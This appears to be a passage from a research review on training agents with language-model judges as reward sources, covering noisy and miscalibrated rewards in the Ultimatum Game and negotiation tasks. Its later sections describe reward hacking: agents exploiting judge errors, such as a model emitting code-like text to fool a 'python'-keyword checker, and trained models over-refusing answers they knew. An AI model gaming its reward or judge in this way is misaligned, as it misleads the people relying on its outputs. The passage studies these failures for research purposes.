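The right action has a higher average reward than the wrong one whenever *e*, the fraction of wrong verdicts, is below one half. With 30% of verdicts wrong, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, so an agent that trains for long enough can choose correctly every time.

It will take longer, though. After *n* tries of each action, chance moves the difference between the two averages by about √(2*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). For the true difference to be twice as large as this, the agent needs

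*n* = 8*e*(1 − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)²

That is about 4 tries of each action when 20% of verdicts are wrong, 48 when 40% are wrong, and 198 when 45% are wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this argument to judges that make one kind of error more often than the other. They define *J* as the share of good outcomes that earn a reward minus the share of bad outcomes that do. In their theory, training improves the agent if *J* is positive and makes it worse if *J* is negative, while the size of *J* affects only the speed. When they trained a language model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. The claim that the size of *J* affects only the speed is less secure, because Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that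 random errors can also lower final accuracy, for instance when the training time is fixed.

The saved verdicts in the Ultimatum Game don't fit this theory, because a wrong verdict stayed the same throughout training. Some averaging between neighbouring splits is still possible, because a network tends to make similar predictions for similar offers. If the verdict at 70% is wrong but those at 68% and 72% are right, the network might still predict correctly at 70%. Averaging can't correct a whole range of wrong verdicts.

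A misplaced threshold produces exactly such a range. If the user's threshold is 30% but the language model applies 35%, an offer of $3.20 out of $10 earns these rewards:

| Agent's action | Reward under the user's criterion | Reward from the model's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 1 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 1 |

The agent learns to reject every offer from 30% up to 35%, and each rejection costs the user between $3.00 and $3.50. If offers are spread evenly, labelling accuracy and agent accuracy are both 95%. If the 5% of errors had instead been random and different each time, the right action would have earned an average reward of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, so the agent could have reached 100% accuracy.

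Designers can correct for random errors if they know the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a formula. If the judge rewards 10% of bad outcomes and fails to reward 20% of good ones, the designer subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides by 0.7. Good outcomes then earn 1 on average and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. In maths training with these error rates, the correction brought results close to those with error-free rewards. It wouldn't help with the misplaced threshold, because rejecting the $3.20 offer would still earn a higher reward than accepting it.

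### Agent accuracy in the three tasks

Besides the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues trained agents on the matrix games and the negotiation over books, hats and balls. The comparison column below gives results for agents trained on the supervised baseline's labels. For the matrix games, it instead gives results for agents trained on the language model's answers when the prompt named no criterion.

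| Task | Language model's labelling accuracy | Agent trained on its verdicts | Comparison agent | Agent trained on the true criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the Ultimatum Game, labelling errors carried over to the trained agents almost one for one. The baseline's labels and the agents trained on them were also equally accurate, at 67%. Removing the task description from the prompt changed labelling accuracy and agent accuracy by similar amounts. Agent accuracy rose by 9 points with one explained example and fell by 5.3 points with ten plain ones. We would expect this pattern if the labelling errors were fixed, because training can't average out fixed errors.

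The matrix-game agents were much more accurate than their labels because they had to find only one correct outcome, while the language model had to identify all of them. Each agent trained for 500 steps to choose one of the four outcomes on behalf of both players, and it counted as accurate if that outcome met the criterion. If two outcomes are Pareto-optimal and the model labels only one of them correct, the agent can still learn to choose that one. Labelling a wrong outcome correct is more harmful, because it then earns the same reward as a right one and the agent may learn to choose it.

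The 88% is the average of 100% for total welfare and equality and 75% for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. An agent that picked outcomes at random would still be right 45% of the time, because 29 of the 64 combinations of game, criterion and outcome are correct with the usual payoffs. The 100% for equality is also less impressive than it sounds, because in Chicken the agent could satisfy the criterion by choosing the outcome in which both players get nothing.

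Negotiation was harder to learn even with perfect rewards. Alice, the agent, first learned to imitate human negotiators, then negotiated against a fixed partner in 250 situations. The REINFORCE method made her moves more likely when the negotiation earned a reward. With the true criterion as the reward, she reached only 84%, partly because some agents trained to be competitive failed to reach a deal more often, which left Alice without a lead. The language model's errors therefore explain only about 4 points of her shortfall.

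The resulting agents behaved differently. The competitive ones finished 2.9 points ahead of their partner on average, and the push-overs finished almost 3 points behind. Nearly all of the versatile agents' moves within a negotiation were different, compared with about half of the stubborn agents'.

### A classifier that nearly always says no

For the versatile style, the supervised baseline matched the language model's labelling accuracy by answering "no" 96% of the time, but it was much worse at training an agent.

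If the model's few "yes" answers were random, Alice earned an average reward of 0.04 for both versatile and repetitive negotiations, so she had no reason to prefer either. A classifier that was right 70% of the time on each kind would have had nearly the same labelling accuracy, but Alice would have earned an average of 0.7 for versatile negotiations and 0.3 for repetitive ones. Rad and colleagues' *J* is 0 for the first classifier and 0.4 for the second.

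The baseline's labelling accuracy also depended on Alice failing to learn. If she had become versatile in every negotiation, a classifier that output "no" 96% of the time would have been right only 4% of the time.

GPT-2 showed a similar gap between labelling and training. Its labels were much more accurate than the baseline's, yet the agents trained on them were nearly 3 points less accurate than the baseline's agents and 49 points less accurate than the agents trained with GPT-3. Kwon and colleagues don't explain the gap, but GPT-2 may also have favoured one answer.

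Even correct verdicts can be poor rewards if they rarely vary. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variation in rewards can make training extremely slow, and that a less accurate source of rewards can then work better than a perfect one. For example, if an agent playing the Proposer must offer exactly half of $10 and tries amounts at random to the cent, a perfect classifier rewards it about once in a thousand tries.

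### Ten users rate the agents

Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which ten users set the criterion. Each user chose a negotiating style, either one of the researchers' four or one of their own, without seeing the researchers' definitions. The choices included polite, considerate, compromising, stubborn and ambitious. Each user read ten negotiations, picked three that did or didn't show the style, and labelled each one yes or no with a short explanation.

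The researchers put these examples into the prompt and trained an agent on the verdicts. They trained a second agent with the yes and no labels reversed. Each user then watched both agents in ten new negotiations and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent matched the chosen style. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

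The result shows that three labels and explanations from an ordinary user can steer an agent toward the style that user chose. But the agent was compared only with one trained to do the opposite, which is easy to beat. The study didn't test an agent trained on the supervised baseline's labels or one trained without a style, so it can't show how much of the 3.72 came from the user's examples. For example, a user who chose "competitive" might have given a fairly high rating to an agent trained only to win points. Ten users are also too few to compare styles, and none of the styles was a fairness criterion, although "considerate" and "compromising" come close.

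### Yes-or-no or graded rewards

A graded reward, such as the probability the model assigns to "yes", would make little difference to a Responder. If the model with the misplaced threshold gives a 55% probability that rejecting $3.20 is right, the agent gets a reward of 0.55 for rejecting and 0.45 for accepting, so it still rejects.

Graded rewards matter more for a Proposer. With yes-or-no rewards and a 30% threshold, offers of 5% and 29% both earn 0, so the rewards don't show the agent that 29% is closer to fair. A graded reward could. However, the probability of "yes" measures the model's confidence, not how unfair an offer is. If the user has stated a 30% threshold, a model could be certain that 29% is too low, although the user would barely mind a shortfall of one percentage point.

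Recent experiments on other tasks don't clearly favour graded or yes-or-no rewards. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four ways of turning a model's judgement into a reward. The yes-or-no version gave the smallest average improvement, 7.3 points, and the logarithm of the probability gave the largest, but each version was trained only once. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), average accuracy was 48.2% with graded rewards and 48.0% with yes-or-no rewards. Grading helped on factual questions and hurt on arithmetic, where an answer with one wrong digit can look nearly right. *R3S* (2026), which trained models on translated maths problems, reports 46.8% with graded rewards and 47.4% with yes-or-no rewards. The last two papers didn't use a language model's confidence as the grade, so they are less relevant to a fairness classifier.

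In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated their judge so that about 80% of the answers it scored at 0.8 were correct, then used its scores to train a small model on maths problems. The small model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when it was trained with the answer key (76.9%). On problems that the small model usually failed, the judge was overconfident, and its scores averaged 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't test a yes-or-no version of the judge's scores, so their result shows that graded rewards can work but not that the grading helped. They also work for the company that built the judge. Their calibration needed about a hundred labels, more than most users of few-shot prompting would have.

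A language model can also write the reward function as code, one of several options described in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024). This seems the better choice for a threshold rule, since the user could read the code, see that the cut-off is 0.35, and change it to 0.30.

### Agents that exploit a judge's mistakes

A Responder can copy a classifier's mistakes but can't learn to exploit them, because it doesn't choose the offers. An agent that chooses the offers can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a Proposer earns the money it keeps, but only if the classifier labels the split fair. The user's threshold for a fair offer is 30% and the classifier's is 25%, so the classifier labels 95% of random splits correctly. The Proposer earns the most by offering exactly 25%. After training, all of its offers fall between the two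 thresholds, where the classifier's accuracy is 0%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested errors of this kind by training language models on arithmetic with a deliberately corrupted checker. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, accuracy improved at first, then levelled off below the accuracy reached with correct rewards. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to earn a reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

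Other errors had very different effects. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model switched formats and training only slowed down. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end. Gupta and Joshi give the model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. The checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so its initial error rate did not predict this failure.

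Real language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, with other language models judging the answers. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 59%. Training the same small model on the true answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the best judge ended up accepting about half of them, including a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

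An agent can only exploit a mistake that it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that training reinforces a pattern only if the agent already produces it sometimes and the judge rewards it. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from that paper's untrained model matched any of 14 known tricks. A Proposer that tries offers at random would find a misplaced threshold much sooner, because one offer in twenty falls in the misjudged range.

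Agents can also extend a judge's mistakes to new cases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had never trained on, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, but still named the capitals of present-day countries. In another test, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, from all accepted to all rejected, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem.

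A fairness classifier could cause the same problem if it wrongly called most unequal splits between a parent and a child unfair. An agent trained on its verdicts might reject all such splits, including some that the classifier would have accepted. If few of the test cases involved families, the average would hardly change.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures aren't a safe standard for fairness classifiers, because most of the research concerns maths, and 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training, with separate results for each category. If the user labelled even a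 few of the final offers from the Proposer above, they would discover that its offers are all too low.
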